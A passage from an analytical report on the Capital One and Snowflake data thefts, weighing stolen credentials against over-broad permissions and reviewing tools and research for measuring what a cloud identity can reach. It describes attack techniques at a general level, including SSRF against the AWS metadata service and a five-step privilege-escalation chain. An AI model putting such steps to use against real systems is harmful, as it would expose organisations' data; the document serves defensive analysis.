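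The conclusion is reasonable for those contractors, but it does not follow from the commands, because none of the four steps requires an administrator's role. An engineer who loads and exports data for one department could have all these permissions in a single schema and no access to the rest of the instance. The command to list tables returns only those the user is allowed to see, so a thief can run it from a login with limited access and get a short list. The commands suggest that the thieves had more than a login for reading reports, at least in the instances the commands came from.

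The indictment makes only one general statement about permissions, that each user had access to "particular portions" of a customer's instance. This describes how Snowflake works and does not specify how large the portions were. AT&T's filing does not mention roles or grants.

The stolen logins could therefore read at least what the thieves took, and nothing in these records rules out access to the whole instance. The records also do not show how much of the access was excess permission. An AT&T engineer planning where to add capacity could have had a good reason to read six months of call totals for the entire network. In that case, the login would have satisfied least privilege and still exposed the records of about 110 million people. The published evidence is also consistent with the login belonging to someone who needed only totals for one city, in which case nearly all of the loss came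 from excess permission.

### Two small losses

Some of the stolen logins yielded little. In a statement in early June 2024, Snowflake acknowledged that an intruder had used stolen credentials to get into a former employee's demo account. It said the account held no sensitive data and was not connected to its production or corporate systems. Prosecutors allege that Moucka and Binns searched one of Snowflake's own instances on 17 and 19 April, which may have been the same intrusion.

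This loss was probably small because the demo account held nothing valuable, not because its permissions were narrow. The first user of a new Snowflake account normally gets the ACCOUNTADMIN role, so whoever took over the demo account could probably read everything in it.

Pure Storage, a maker of data storage equipment now called Everpure, lost more than that but far less than AT&T. Everpure's *Unauthorized Access to Telemetry Information* reports that an intruder entered a single Snowflake "data analytics workspace". It contained company names, usernames, email addresses and software version numbers, which the company's equipment sends back to help with customer support. It did not contain passwords for the equipment or any data that customers store on it.

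Here too, the contents of the workspace explain more about what was exposed than the login's permissions do. According to Everpure, its equipment never sends out passwords or customers' files, so even the broadest Snowflake role could not have opened them. Everpure does not say whether the intruder could read everything in the workspace.

Everpure had several Snowflake instances and hired an outside security firm to look for intrusions in all of them. The firm found no further access. This is some evidence that the boundary between instances limited the loss, although Everpure chose and paid the firm and published only the firm's conclusions. The thieves may also have had no login for the other instances.

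AT&T's loss came from one "workspace" as well. The two companies used almost the same words for what the intruders entered, but AT&T's workspace held the calling patterns of much of the country, while the other held software version numbers. A better test of permissions would compare two logins stolen from the same instance, one with broad grants and one with narrow, but neither the indictment nor these company statements describe such a pair.

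### Many logins instead of one role

As far as the court papers show, one role at Capital One gave access to all the buckets from which the intruder copied data. Changing that role's permissions might have protected nearly everyone affected. The Snowflake thefts had no equivalent point of control, because each Snowflake customer sets its own grants, and a login at one has no permissions at another except on tables the other has chosen to share. If AT&T had narrowed its users' grants in March 2024, its own customers would have been safer, but the retailer's gift card numbers and the European company's payroll would have been just as exposed.

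Across the whole campaign, the thieves could steal at most the data that the stolen logins could read in the instances those logins opened. Thieves can therefore steal more by collecting more logins as well as by finding ones with broader access.

A customer can also divide its data among several instances, but this limits the damage only if the logins are separate too. The client whose question prompted SpecterOps's analysis had about ten instances. If an engineer uses the same password in all ten, a thief who steals it can log in to all of them.

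The Snowflake campaign resembled the 2019 thefts in that Thompson also collected credentials from some 200 organisations, and each credential gave access only to what its owner's policies allowed. The main difference is that nearly all the people known to have been affected by Thompson's thefts had their data in Capital One's files, whereas the Snowflake campaign caused very large losses at several companies that had little in common apart from their supplier.

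### Later thefts from Snowflake instances

Thieves have continued to copy data out of Snowflake since 2024. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, describes how a criminal group that Google calls UNC3944 took sensitive data from Snowflake databases and sent it directly to its own S3 buckets. The group is known for phoning company help desks and posing as employees to get their passwords and second login factors reset. Google does not say how the group got into Snowflake in these cases or what permissions its logins had.

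In April 2026 thieves took a different route, through Anodot, a software provider that many Snowflake customers had given access to their data. Anodot's software analyses business data and looks for anything unusual. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers*, a warning from an industry group for retailers and hotels, reports that the thieves broke into the provider and stole the tokens it used to connect to customers' systems. Snowflake said that a small number of its customers were affected and that its own systems had no flaw.

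The best-known victim was Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto*. The thieves used Anodot's tokens to log in as a service account, an identity for a program rather than a person, and took 78.6 million records, according to Mitiga's *ShinyHunters & Rockstar* (2026). By then Snowflake required multi-factor authentication for its users, but a program cannot answer a phone prompt, and a stolen token works without one.

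Mitiga, which sells tools for detecting such thefts, blames the broad permissions that outside services often receive. That may be true in general, but Mitiga does not publish the permissions Rockstar had given Anodot, and what is known of the stolen data suggests they were narrower. TechNadu's *Rockstar Games Data Breach Reportedly Leaked Analytics via Prior Anodot Security Incident* reports that the thieves described the data as mostly internal analytics about Rockstar's online services and customer support. An analytics service needs to read that sort of data. Rockstar said that the thieves had accessed a "limited amount" of unimportant company information and that its players were unaffected.

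If both descriptions are right, much of the theft would have been possible even with narrow permissions. Rockstar could still have reduced it by giving Anodot daily totals instead of detailed records, if totals were enough to spot unusual changes. That would not have protected Anodot's other clients, because each had decided separately how much of its data Anodot could read. The thieves had to break into only one company to get working tokens for several.

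## What investigators, companies and officials blamed

Nearly everyone who publicly explained the two thefts had something at stake. AWS and Snowflake wanted to keep their customers' trust, Capital One was facing lawsuits, and one of the two senators who criticised AWS was running for president. But some of them could see logs, policies or internal reports that are missing from the court papers, so their explanations are useful evidence if read with those interests in mind.

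### What AWS and Capital One said

Capital One and AWS publicly blamed a "firewall misconfiguration", according to TechTarget. That explains how the intruder got the credential, but not why the credential gave access to credit card applications. Capital One had little reason to raise that question while customers were suing it, and it declined to comment on the record to Krebs on Security (2019).

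On 13 August 2019, AWS's head of security, Stephen Schmidt, answered questions from Senator Ron Wyden in a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*. Schmidt wrote that the attack occurred because of an error in a firewall Capital One had installed, "exacerbated by permissions set by Capital One that were likely broader than intended". He added that SSRF was "not the primary factor", but only one of several ways an intruder might have reached the data after getting through the firewall.

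Both of the causes Schmidt named were settings that Capital One controlled, which suited AWS. His remark about permissions still deserves some weight, because AWS stores and applies its customers' policies and could have looked up what the role was able to read. His word "likely" may express doubt about what the bank intended rather than about what the policy allowed, since CIO Dive quotes him as saying that only customers know "what they intended with resources under their control". The remark also fits the bank's own logs, in which the firewall role did not normally list buckets. But Schmidt did not say how much broader the permissions were, so his remark would fit a role that could read anywhere from two buckets too many to 700 too many.

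AWS also promised to scan the internet for customers' misconfigured firewalls and to "redouble" its efforts to help customers reduce their permissions, CIO Dive reports. It had already pointed Krebs on Security to Access Advisor, an AWS tool for finding roles with more permissions than they need.

### The senators' case against AWS

Wyden had suggested in August 2019 that AWS might share the blame. Finextra's *US lawmakers intensify questioning over Capital One data breach* (2019) quotes his argument that if several organisations make similar configuration errors, it is time to ask whether the technology itself should be safer. Thompson got working credentials from at least 200 organisations, which supports his argument. AWS could answer that she had scanned millions of addresses to find them, so most of its customers had avoided the error.

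In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate AWS. They wrote that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about its weakness to SSRF and "shares some responsibility" for the theft, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office. CRN reports that their main evidence was that a researcher had demonstrated the problem in 2014, and that Google had built in mandatory protections in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017. The senators also cited a 2018 email in which a security expert urged Amazon to copy its competitors. An Amazon official replied that the company would consider the suggestion, according to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*.

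Warren was campaigning for president on a promise to break up large technology companies, including Amazon. An AWS spokesperson called the letter "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians" and argued that the intruder could have used other methods instead of SSRF, "given the level of access already gained". The FTC confirmed only that it had received the letter.

Whether AWS was right about the other methods depends on what access the intruder already had. An intruder who could run any command on the server could have requested its credential directly, without SSRF. But the evidence from Thompson's trial suggests that she could only relay requests through the firewall. That would have left her far fewer options, and the AWS spokesperson did not name any. The senators therefore probably had the better argument on this point.

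AWS had a practical reason for not changing its metadata service sooner. Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare who criticised AWS over the theft, acknowledged to Krebs on Security that a change could break customers' existing software.

AWS changed the service in November 2019, within weeks of the senators' letter. It introduced a second version in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, but maintained that the first was "fully secure". A single plain request to the first version was enough to get the server's credential. The second version requires a program to get a token first, using a different type of request, and attach it to each later request. Many SSRF flaws let an outsider choose the address a server contacts but not the type of request it sends, so they can't be used to get the token.

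Datadog Security Labs describes two further safeguards. The new version refuses token requests containing a header that proxies often add to forwarded traffic. It also sends the token in a packet that expires after one step across the network, so a misconfigured firewall will not pass it on.

These changes would probably have stopped the Capital One theft, though an open proxy that forwarded every type of request unaltered might still have let the intruder complete both steps. A critique on dotat.at calls the new version's technical merits "underwhelming" and argues that it mostly allowed AWS to respond to criticism. Customers also had to opt in, and Datadog Security Labs found that they were slow to do so. AWS did not announce until 2023 that new types of server would support only the second version unless a customer turned the first back on (InfoQ, 2023).

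### What the bank's regulators found

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million on 6 August 2020. It faulted the bank for failing to assess the risks properly before moving major systems to the cloud, and for being slow to fix the resulting problems (OCC, 2020).

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) dated the failures to around 2015. It faulted some of the bank's network security, its controls against data loss and its handling of alerts. It also found that the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and that the board had not held managers to account for some of those the auditors did raise. At the same time, the Federal Reserve (2020), which supervises the bank's parent company, ordered improvements to risk management and governance. It ended that order in July 2023 (Federal Reserve, 2023).

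The OCC did not mention the firewall role or its permissions. Its closest requirement was for "effective controls to identify and protect sensitive customer information", which could include narrower permissions but could equally mean encryption. The omission is weak evidence that permissions were unimportant. The OCC also told the bank to carry out corrective actions from a 2019 examination. The published order does not include those instructions (Hamblin, 2020, *OCC fines Capital One US$80 million for bad IT controls*). The order refers to a "root cause analysis" of the theft, which would be the natural place to discuss the role's policy.

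The OCC's findings carry some authority because bank examiners can see internal documents. But the order was a settlement in which Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it covers years of management rather than one intrusion. The OCC had also regulated the bank throughout its move to the cloud, which gave it a reason to blame only the bank.

### Mandiant's three causes

Mandiant published its account of the Snowflake thefts on 10 June 2024. Cybersecurity Dive (2024) lists three factors that it found the successful attacks had in common:

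- the users' logins did not require multi-factor authentication;
- the stolen passwords still worked;
- the customers had not limited logins to trusted network locations.

Thieves had obtained most of the passwords with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024) reports that some customers had not changed the passwords for as long as four years. Mandiant and Snowflake found that the login details for at least 79.7 percent of the accounts the thieves used had leaked before the campaign. The three factors do not include excess permissions. Mandiant came closest to mentioning them when it warned that thieves could get "administrator-level privileges" from a contractor's laptop, as The Stack reports.

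Mandiant had investigated victims' systems directly, and SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that the firm traced every case it handled to a customer's stolen credentials. But Mandiant was also helping Snowflake with its own investigation, and Snowflake had an interest in the conclusion that nobody had breached its systems. All three factors were customers' settings or habits, but Snowflake had allowed those settings and began planning to require stronger protection only after the thefts.

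Permissions are probably missing from the list because Mandiant was looking for what the victims had in common, and permissions likely varied from one victim to the next. Mandiant was also trying to help other customers keep the thieves out, and turning on multi-factor authentication is much faster than reviewing every role in a large company. Snowflake's interest in blaming customers does not explain the omission, because customers set permissions too, and blaming broad grants would have been just as convenient for Snowflake.

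If every victim lacked multi-factor authentication, its absence does not explain why AT&T lost so much more than the others. The difference must come from something that varied between victims, such as how much data each customer stored, what each login could read or how much the thieves chose to copy.

A year later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* (2025) similarly blamed the thieves' entry on weak authentication, including a failure to change credentials. It recommended least privilege, but as the last of six preventive measures and without describing any login that had too much access. The Alliance matches each incident to its own catalogue of security controls, so the recommendation may be standard advice rather than a finding about the victims.

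The Cloud Security Alliance differs from Mandiant mainly on who is responsible. It argues that suppliers should make the safe setting the default and plan for users who don't turn on a second login factor. Wyden said something similar about AWS in 2019.

### Causes of entry and causes of size

In his letter to Wyden, Schmidt had already separated two questions. He wrote that the attack "occurred due to" the firewall error and that permissions "exacerbated" it. The same distinction can be applied to every factor that the various parties named, by imagining the theft without it:

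| Factor | Who named it | Without it, would the thieves have got a working credential? | How much could that credential have read? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misconfigured firewall | Capital One and AWS | Not by this route | The same |
| Metadata service open to SSRF | Wyden and Warren | Probably not | The same |
| Broad permissions on the firewall role | AWS | Yes | Less, and perhaps no customer data |
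| Poor data loss controls and handling of alerts | OCC | Yes | The same, but with less time to copy it |
| No multi-factor authentication | Mandiant | In most cases, no | The same |
| Old passwords still valid | Mandiant | In many cases, no | The same |
| No limits on login locations | Mandiant | In most cases, no | The same |
| Excess permissions in Snowflake | Cloud Security Alliance, as a general remedy | Yes | Less, if the login had any |

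Most of these factors affected whether the thieves got in. Permissions affected how much they could take once they had. For a single credential, this can be written as

data stolen ≤ E × R

where E is 1 if the thief gets a working credential and 0 if not, and R is the credential's reach. If either is zero, the thief takes nothing. "The credential was the cause" and "the permissions were the cause" can therefore both be true of the same theft. The first explains why Capital One lost any data at all, and the second why the loss could include applications from 100 million people.

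The distinction does not hold when an identity needs none of the valuable data. If the firewall had no reason to read credit card applications, R should have been zero for those files, and correct permissions would have prevented their theft as completely as a correctly configured firewall. When a job does require the data, as an AT&T network engineer's might, protecting it depends on keeping thieves from using the login.

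Changing exposed passwords would probably have prevented less than the four-fifths of losses that the 79.7 percent figure might suggest. An infostealer that is still on a computer can copy the new password too, and blocking most of the stolen logins does not protect an instance if one of those left can read the same data. If thieves hold five logins to an instance and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being blocked, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If all five can read the customer database, the thieves will probably still be able to steal it.

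Multi-factor authentication and limits on login locations would have blocked more of the thieves, because a correct password alone would not have been enough. But the Rockstar Games theft showed that a second factor does not stop every thief. *Threat landscape*, a set of notes on Snowflake's security, reports that in 2026 Snowflake still leaves customers to decide whether to limit login locations.

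AWS claimed that other methods would have worked equally well for the Capital One intruder. If that is true, fixing SSRF alone would have achieved little, and the bank's best protection would have been a role that could read less, because the role would have given access to the same data whichever method the intruder used.

Making a credential harder to steal and limiting what it can reach can reduce the expected loss equally, yet leave very different losses when a theft does happen. Suppose a login that can read 100 million records has a 10 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. If a thief would copy everything, the expected loss is 10 million records a year. Stronger authentication that cuts the chance of theft to 1 percent reduces the expected loss to 1 million, as does limiting the login to 10 million records. But if the login is stolen anyway, the thief gets 100 million records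 under stronger authentication and 10 million under narrower permissions.

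## Calculating how much data one identity can reach

The published records of both thefts leave out the stolen credentials' permissions, so outsiders can only infer what each credential could read. Before any theft, a company can use its own policies to calculate what each of its credentials can read.

### Following the links between roles

Picture every identity as a point, with an arrow from one identity to another whenever the first can take on the second. If Read(i) is the data that identity i can read with its own permissions, its reach is

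Reach(i) = Read(i) ∪ Read(j₁) ∪ Read(j₂) ∪ …

where j₁, j₂ and so on are all the roles at the end of some path of arrows from i, however long. The symbol ∪ combines sets and counts anything that appears in several of them only once.

Suppose a reporting program can read bucket A and can take on an analyst role. The analyst role can read buckets B and C and can take on an archive role, which can read C and D. The program can therefore reach A, B, C and D, although D does not appear in its own policies.

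Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, find such sets by repetition. In each round, every identity receives the permissions of the roles it can take on, and the rounds continue until a round adds nothing. In the example, the program gains B and C in the first round, while the analyst role gains D. The program gains D in the second round, and the third changes nothing. The procedure always finishes, even if two roles can take each other on, because the number of permissions is finite.

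Passing permissions along the arrows is safer than passing lists of readable data. Adding up what each role can read would miss any Snowflake table that a user can query only by combining two roles. The calculation includes such tables if it adds up the permissions before working out what they allow.

### Asking whether an identity can read a bucket

Even the first term, Read(i), is hard to work out in AWS, because policies can contain wildcards, conditions and "deny" statements, and nobody can test every possible request. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, an AWS tool that instead turns a policy into a logical formula. The formula has three main variables: the identity, the action and the resource. It is true for exactly those requests that match at least one "allow" statement and no "deny" statement.

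To check that a program cannot read the "payroll" bucket, an administrator can write a second policy that allows everything except reading "payroll". Zelkova then looks for a request that the program's policy allows and the second policy does not. It passes the search to an SMT solver, a type of program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If the program's policy covers only files whose names start with "invoices/", no file can match both "invoices/" and "payroll", so the solver proves that the program cannot read "payroll". The proof covers every file name, including those of files that don't exist yet. If the policy has an asterisk as its resource, the check fails.

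An example from Backes and colleagues shows why reading a policy by eye isn't enough. A university wants students to see an exam but not the answers, so its policy allows everyone to read the course folder and denies students the answer file. The policy looks sensible, but it lets people outside the university read the answers, because "everyone" includes them and the denial applies only to students.

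Wildcards make these questions very hard in the worst case. Backes and colleagues classify the problem as PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every policy. Most real policies are much simpler. In a sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99 percent within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time. *Zelkova*, a talk by its developers, reported that the tool handled over a billion queries a day.

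Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but access often depends on several, and combining the separate answers can give the wrong result. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace that tries to read a bucket called Photo in another company's account. Ace's own policy allows it to read Photo. The bucket's policy doesn't mention Ace, but it gives Ace's account access. AWS allows the request because the account can pass its access on to its roles. Someone who checked the bucket's policy for Ace alone would wrongly conclude that Ace could not read the photos.

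Barnett and colleagues built a tool that handles this by also answering the bucket question for the account. They compared it with the software AWS uses to decide requests, and the two agreed on all of the roughly 1,500 policy combinations tested. The comparison also turned up two cases that AWS's public documentation had described incompletely. All seven researchers work for AWS, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the decision software is closed. But Amazon relies on the tool, for example to find every identity that can access customers' payment and health records.

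AWS offers a similar analysis, in which a customer selects important buckets and AWS lists the users and roles in the organisation that could read or otherwise use each one. The analysis covers whole buckets rather than individual files, repeats every 24 hours, and does not work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. Because it starts from buckets rather than identities, Capital One would have had to select all 700 buckets and note which lists included its firewall role to find that role's reach. AWS charges for each resource it monitors, so a customer may select only the buckets it already worries about and miss a forgotten one that the firewall can read.

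### Counting requests instead of data

Knowing whether a policy allows access to each bucket does not show how much broader it is than another policy. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) counts the requests that a policy allows. Its first example is a simplified guess at the Capital One policy, which lets a role list and read everything. The paper compares this policy with one that covers a single bucket called "firewall" and another that covers only two files in that bucket. If names can be up to 20 characters long, the broadest policy allows reading 2.50 × 10³⁶ more resources than the single-bucket policy, which allows reading 1.05 × 10²⁰ more than the two-file policy.

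These numbers count possible names, not stored files. There are about 10²⁰ ways to complete a 20-character name that starts with "firewall/", whether the bucket holds a billion files or none. A bucket called "fw" would have a count about 80 billion times higher than one called "firewall", because its shorter name leaves more characters free.

The count also gives too little weight to the most dangerous permission, the one to read files. When AWS mistakenly let its automated support systems read customers' files in 2021, the systems' policy allowed 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ requests by this measure. Removing the read permission cut the count by only a fifth, to 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵, although it ended all access to the files' contents. Eiers and colleagues note that their tool can count only a company's real resources if the company supplies a list of them. For a policy that allows reading, that count comes much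 closer to measuring how much data an identity can reach, though it still counts an empty file the same as a file of 100 million credit card applications.

### When a thief can change the rules

All these methods calculate reach from the current policies. A thief whose stolen identity has permission to change policies can extend that reach, which is called privilege escalation.

Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, describe an administrator role for one department, "dept2", and a bucket that admits only roles from "dept1". The administrator can create and edit roles in its own department but cannot change its own permissions. A tool that checks current policies would correctly report that this role cannot read the bucket. A thief with its credential could still read it in five steps:

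1. Create a new role in dept2.
2. Give the new role broad permissions over storage.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the policy that protects the bucket.
5. Read the files.

Shevrin and Margalit find such chains with model checking, in which a computer checks every possible sequence of actions until it finds one that reaches the target or proves that none exists. Their program found chains of up to five steps among hundreds of resources in under a minute. Its proofs of safety cover only the attack techniques included in the model, so a proof from this kind of tool gives a weaker guarantee than Zelkova's proof about a fixed policy.

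In the graph, a permission of this kind is an arrow that the thief can draw. Hu and Khurshid went through more than 14,000 AWS operations to find all the ways of drawing one. They grouped the results into 219 templates of five kinds:

- asking AWS for more permissions directly;
- getting another program to make the request;
- joining a group or taking on a role that has the permissions;
- running code as another identity;
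- creating or resetting another identity's credentials.

Hu and Khurshid illustrate their method with a version of the Capital One theft in which the server's own role could not read storage but could take on a second role that could. Martini's complaint describes both the listing and the copying of files under a single role. An administrator would have to remove a different permission in each case, but the stolen credential would reach the same files.

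Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that, if users can create new objects and pass rights around, no single algorithm can determine for every possible set of rules whether a given user could ever acquire a given right. The question may still be answerable for a particular system. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, discusses a simpler set of rules, under which users can only take, grant, create and remove rights. Under these rules, a computer can answer the question in time proportional to the size of the graph.

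AWS's rules are more complicated than Bishop's, partly because a thief may gain access by removing something, as in the fourth step above. This is easy to overlook. Tripunitara and Li found in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that one of the 1976 proofs, about a restricted class of systems, wrongly assumed that rights only accumulate.

### Expected loss and the worst single theft

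Once a company knows the reach of each identity, it can estimate how much it stands to lose. Let pᵢ be the chance that someone steals identity i's credential in a given year, and let V be the value of a set of data, meaning the harm its owner would suffer if a thief copied it. Then

expected loss per year = p₁ × V(Reach(1)) + p₂ × V(Reach(2)) + …

with one term for every identity. This usually overstates the loss, because it assumes that a thief takes everything within reach, and it counts a file twice if thieves copy it through two different credentials.

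Imagine a company with 700 buckets of equal value, where each credential has a 1 percent chance of theft per year. Four ways of arranging its permissions give very different results:

| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Worst single theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One role reads all 700 buckets | 0.01 × 700 = 7 buckets | 700 buckets |
| Ten roles read 70 different buckets each | 10 × 0.01 × 70 = 7 buckets | 70 buckets |
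| Ten roles each read all 700 buckets | 10 × 0.01 × 700 = 70 buckets | 700 buckets |
| One role reads only the 70 buckets it needs | 0.01 × 70 = 0.7 buckets | 70 buckets |

Splitting one role into ten does not change the expected loss, because the company has ten times as many credentials to lose but each theft exposes a tenth as much data. The chance that thieves steal at least one credential in a year rises from 1 percent to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. Most companies would still prefer the split, because they can recover from losing 70 buckets more easily than from losing 700, and the first theft gives them a warning that may help them protect the rest.

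Creating ten roles without narrowing their permissions is the worst choice in the table. It can happen unintentionally, for example if engineers copy a broad policy each time they set up a new program.

Removing unneeded permissions lowers both the expected loss and the worst possible theft. If the single role uses only 70 of its 700 buckets, removing its access to the other 630 cuts both by 90 percent, and the program works as before. How much a real company would gain depends on how many excess permissions its identities hold.

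Splitting access among ten roles limits the worst theft only if a thief who gets one credential does not also get the others. If the ten roles belong to ten servers behind the same misconfigured firewall, one flaw could expose all ten, and the worst case is 700 buckets again. Suppose half of each role's 1 percent annual risk comes from this shared flaw. The expected loss is 0.005 × 700 + 10 × 0.005 × 70, which is still 7 buckets, but the company has a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing all 700 at once. If the ten thefts were independent, the chance of losing all ten credentials in a year would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

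An eleventh role that can assume the other ten undoes the split in the same way, because it can reach all 700 buckets. A single program that holds all ten credentials because it needs every bucket also undoes it. To benefit from the split, the company would have to divide the program too and run the parts on separate servers.

Splitting does lower the expected loss when pieces of data are worth far more together than apart. To exploit Capital One's tokenised Social Security numbers, for example, a thief needs both the tokens and the list that matches them to real numbers. Suppose the two are worth 100 together and nothing separately. If one role can read both and has a 1 percent yearly chance of theft, the expected loss is 1. If a separate role reads each and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is one in 10,000, and the expected loss falls to 0.01. The formula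 above would give zero for the separate roles because it covers one credential at a time, so a company with such data has to add the combinations itself.

### Parisel's scores for Azure

Few companies know how likely thieves are to steal a particular credential or can put a value on every bucket. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) proposes two scores for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that need neither number.

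Azure arranges an organisation's resources as a tree. The tenant, at the top, covers the whole organisation. Management groups are below it and can contain further groups. Subscriptions are at the bottom and hold databases and storage containers (Azure's equivalent of buckets). Parisel numbers the levels from 0 for the tenant to at most 7 for a subscription.

The first score, which Parisel calls the blast radius, runs from 0 to 1 and rates how widely an identity's access to data spreads across the tree. For each pair of permissions to read or write data, Parisel finds the smallest part of the tree that contains both and calls its depth d. The pair then scores

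k ÷ 2^(2d+1)

where k is 2 if the identity can both read and write at the higher of the two places, and 1 if it can do only one of these. The identity's blast radius is the highest score among its pairs. If it has just one permission, d is the depth of the place where it holds that permission.

An identity that can write to one management group at depth 3 scores 1 ÷ 2⁷, or 0.0078125. If it can also read a group in another branch, and the two branches meet at depth 1, it scores 1 ÷ 2³, or 0.125, 16 times as much. An identity that can read and write throughout the tenant scores the maximum of 1.

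The score is seriously flawed as a measure of theft because it ignores how much data a role can reach within a subscription. Parisel counts access to anything inside a subscription as access to the subscription, reasoning that the risk to important data "remains fundamentally the same". In a subscription at depth 4, a role that can read one container scores 1 ÷ 2⁹, or about 0.002, and so does a role that can read 700. If the containers are equally valuable, the second role's expected loss is 700 times as large.

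The Capital One theft fits this pattern. The closest AWS equivalent of a subscription is an account, and the command the intruder used to list buckets shows only the buckets in one account. If the stolen files were all in that account, the bank could have cut its firewall role's access from 700 buckets to one without changing the role's score.

The score can even rank identities in the wrong order, because it measures how far apart an identity's data is in the organisation, which has little to do with how much data there is. A role that reads one container in each of two subscriptions, with only the tenant in common, scores 0.5, which is 256 times the score of the role that reads 700 containers in one subscription. Parisel designed the score to catch identities that cross boundaries, such as those between countries or between test and live systems, and it does that well.

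Parisel also mistakenly claims to prove that the pair scores form an ultrametric, a kind of distance in which no two points are further apart than the larger of their distances to any third point. Three permissions in separate branches that meet at depth 1 provide a counterexample. The first allows reading at depth 2, the second allows reading at depth 3, and the third is a wildcard at depth 3. The first scores 0.125 with each of the others, but those two score 0.25 with each other. An administrator can still calculate the blast radius without this property, because it is just the highest pair score.

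Parisel's second score, the WAR distance (for write, action and read), ranks identities by their power to change settings in Azure, a power that allows privilege escalation. The score is the sum of a write weight between 100 and 900, an action weight between 20 and 90, and a read weight between 2 and 9. Each weight depends on the highest level at which the identity holds that kind of permission, and is zero if it holds none. A full administrator of the tenant scores 900 + 90 + 9 = 999, and an identity with all three kinds of permission across a subscription, but no wildcard, scores 400 + 70 + 7 = 477.

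Parisel describes each list of weights as "super-increasing", meaning that each number is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, and concludes from this that no two combinations have the same total. The lists do not have this property. The write weights, for example, begin 100, 200, 300, and 300 is equal to 100 + 200. The conclusion is still correct, because an identity gets at most one weight from each list and the three weights occupy the hundreds, the tens and the units. A total of 477 can therefore only come from 400, 70 and 7.

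Like the first score, the WAR distance does not account for quantity. Parisel acknowledges that an identity that controls many subscriptions gets the same total as one that controls a single subscription.

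## Measurements of excess permissions in real cloud systems

How much a company gains by removing excess permissions depends on how many its identities hold. Academics have estimated that number from public code, and security companies from their customers' live accounts. Both have mostly counted permissions, which is easier than counting the data they give access to.

### How PrivLess separates granted from needed

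Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs, called functions, when triggered. Each function runs under a role, so a thief who breaks into a function gets its role's credentials.

In October 2025 the researchers searched GitHub for projects labelled "serverless" and kept those with at least ten stars, a rough sign of popularity. They also required projects to use a deployment tool called the Serverless Framework, because it lets developers write an application's permissions in a file next to its code. This left 2,244 AWS applications in languages their software could analyse. Only 886 defined a policy for at least one function, and the analysis finished on 789 of those, which contained 1,293 functions.

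Their program, PrivLess, works out what each function needs in four steps:

1. It finds every call the function's code makes to AWS, including calls in other files the function uses.
2. It looks up the permission each call requires, in a table the researchers compiled from AWS's software and documentation.
3. It drops any permission the developer did not grant, on the assumption that the application works as written.
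4. It adds back some granted permissions that the code might use indirectly, if the function already uses the same service in the same way.

PrivLess counts everything else in the developer's policy as excess.

### What the 789 applications held

PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7 percent. Applications were granted a median of 9 permissions and needed a median of 1.

The means are much higher. In their results, Yeboah-Duako and Datta report means of 683.37 permissions granted and 2.40 needed per application. In their introduction, the means are 418.75 and 1.55, and they do not explain the difference. Dividing their totals (538,390 granted and 1,896 needed) by the number of functions gives about 416 and 1.47, so the introduction may contain means per function from an earlier run.

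Neither mean describes a typical application. If nine applications have 9 permissions each and a tenth has 6,750, the median is 9 and the mean is 683. The real figures are almost as skewed. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their actions averaged 2,878 permissions, while the other 605 averaged fewer than 15, so under a quarter of the applications held 98 percent of the permissions granted.

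The mean also depends on how many actions AWS offers. Yeboah-Duako and Datta count 106 actions behind the wildcard "s3:\*" in one part of their paper and 229 in another. The second count more than doubles the excess of an application that uses this wildcard, although a thief could do the same things with the wildcard under either count.

The 47.7 percent figure is probably too low. PrivLess found excess permissions in only 59.2 percent of the applications with action wildcards, so about 75 such applications apparently had none. Yet most of the wildcards cover every action in a service, and hardly any program needs all of those. The researchers also write that only 26.1 percent of applications had permissions closely matching their needs, which would leave nearly three-quarters with a mismatch. PrivLess may have missed some excess because it found no AWS calls in some applications and so had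 nothing to compare their permissions with.

PrivLess can also mistake a necessary permission for an excess one, because it misses calls that a function makes through some third-party software or by contacting AWS directly. When the researchers ran several applications with reduced policies, one function broke for this reason.

The percentages for individual applications can be even more misleading. One photo management application had a single policy with 29 permissions, shared by 18 functions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta count this as 18 × 29 = 522 permissions granted, but they count the 22 permissions the application needs just once, and so report a reduction of 95.8 percent. PrivLess gave all 22 permissions to every function. Counting both policies the same way gives a reduction from 29 to 22, or 24 percent.

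### One policy for every function

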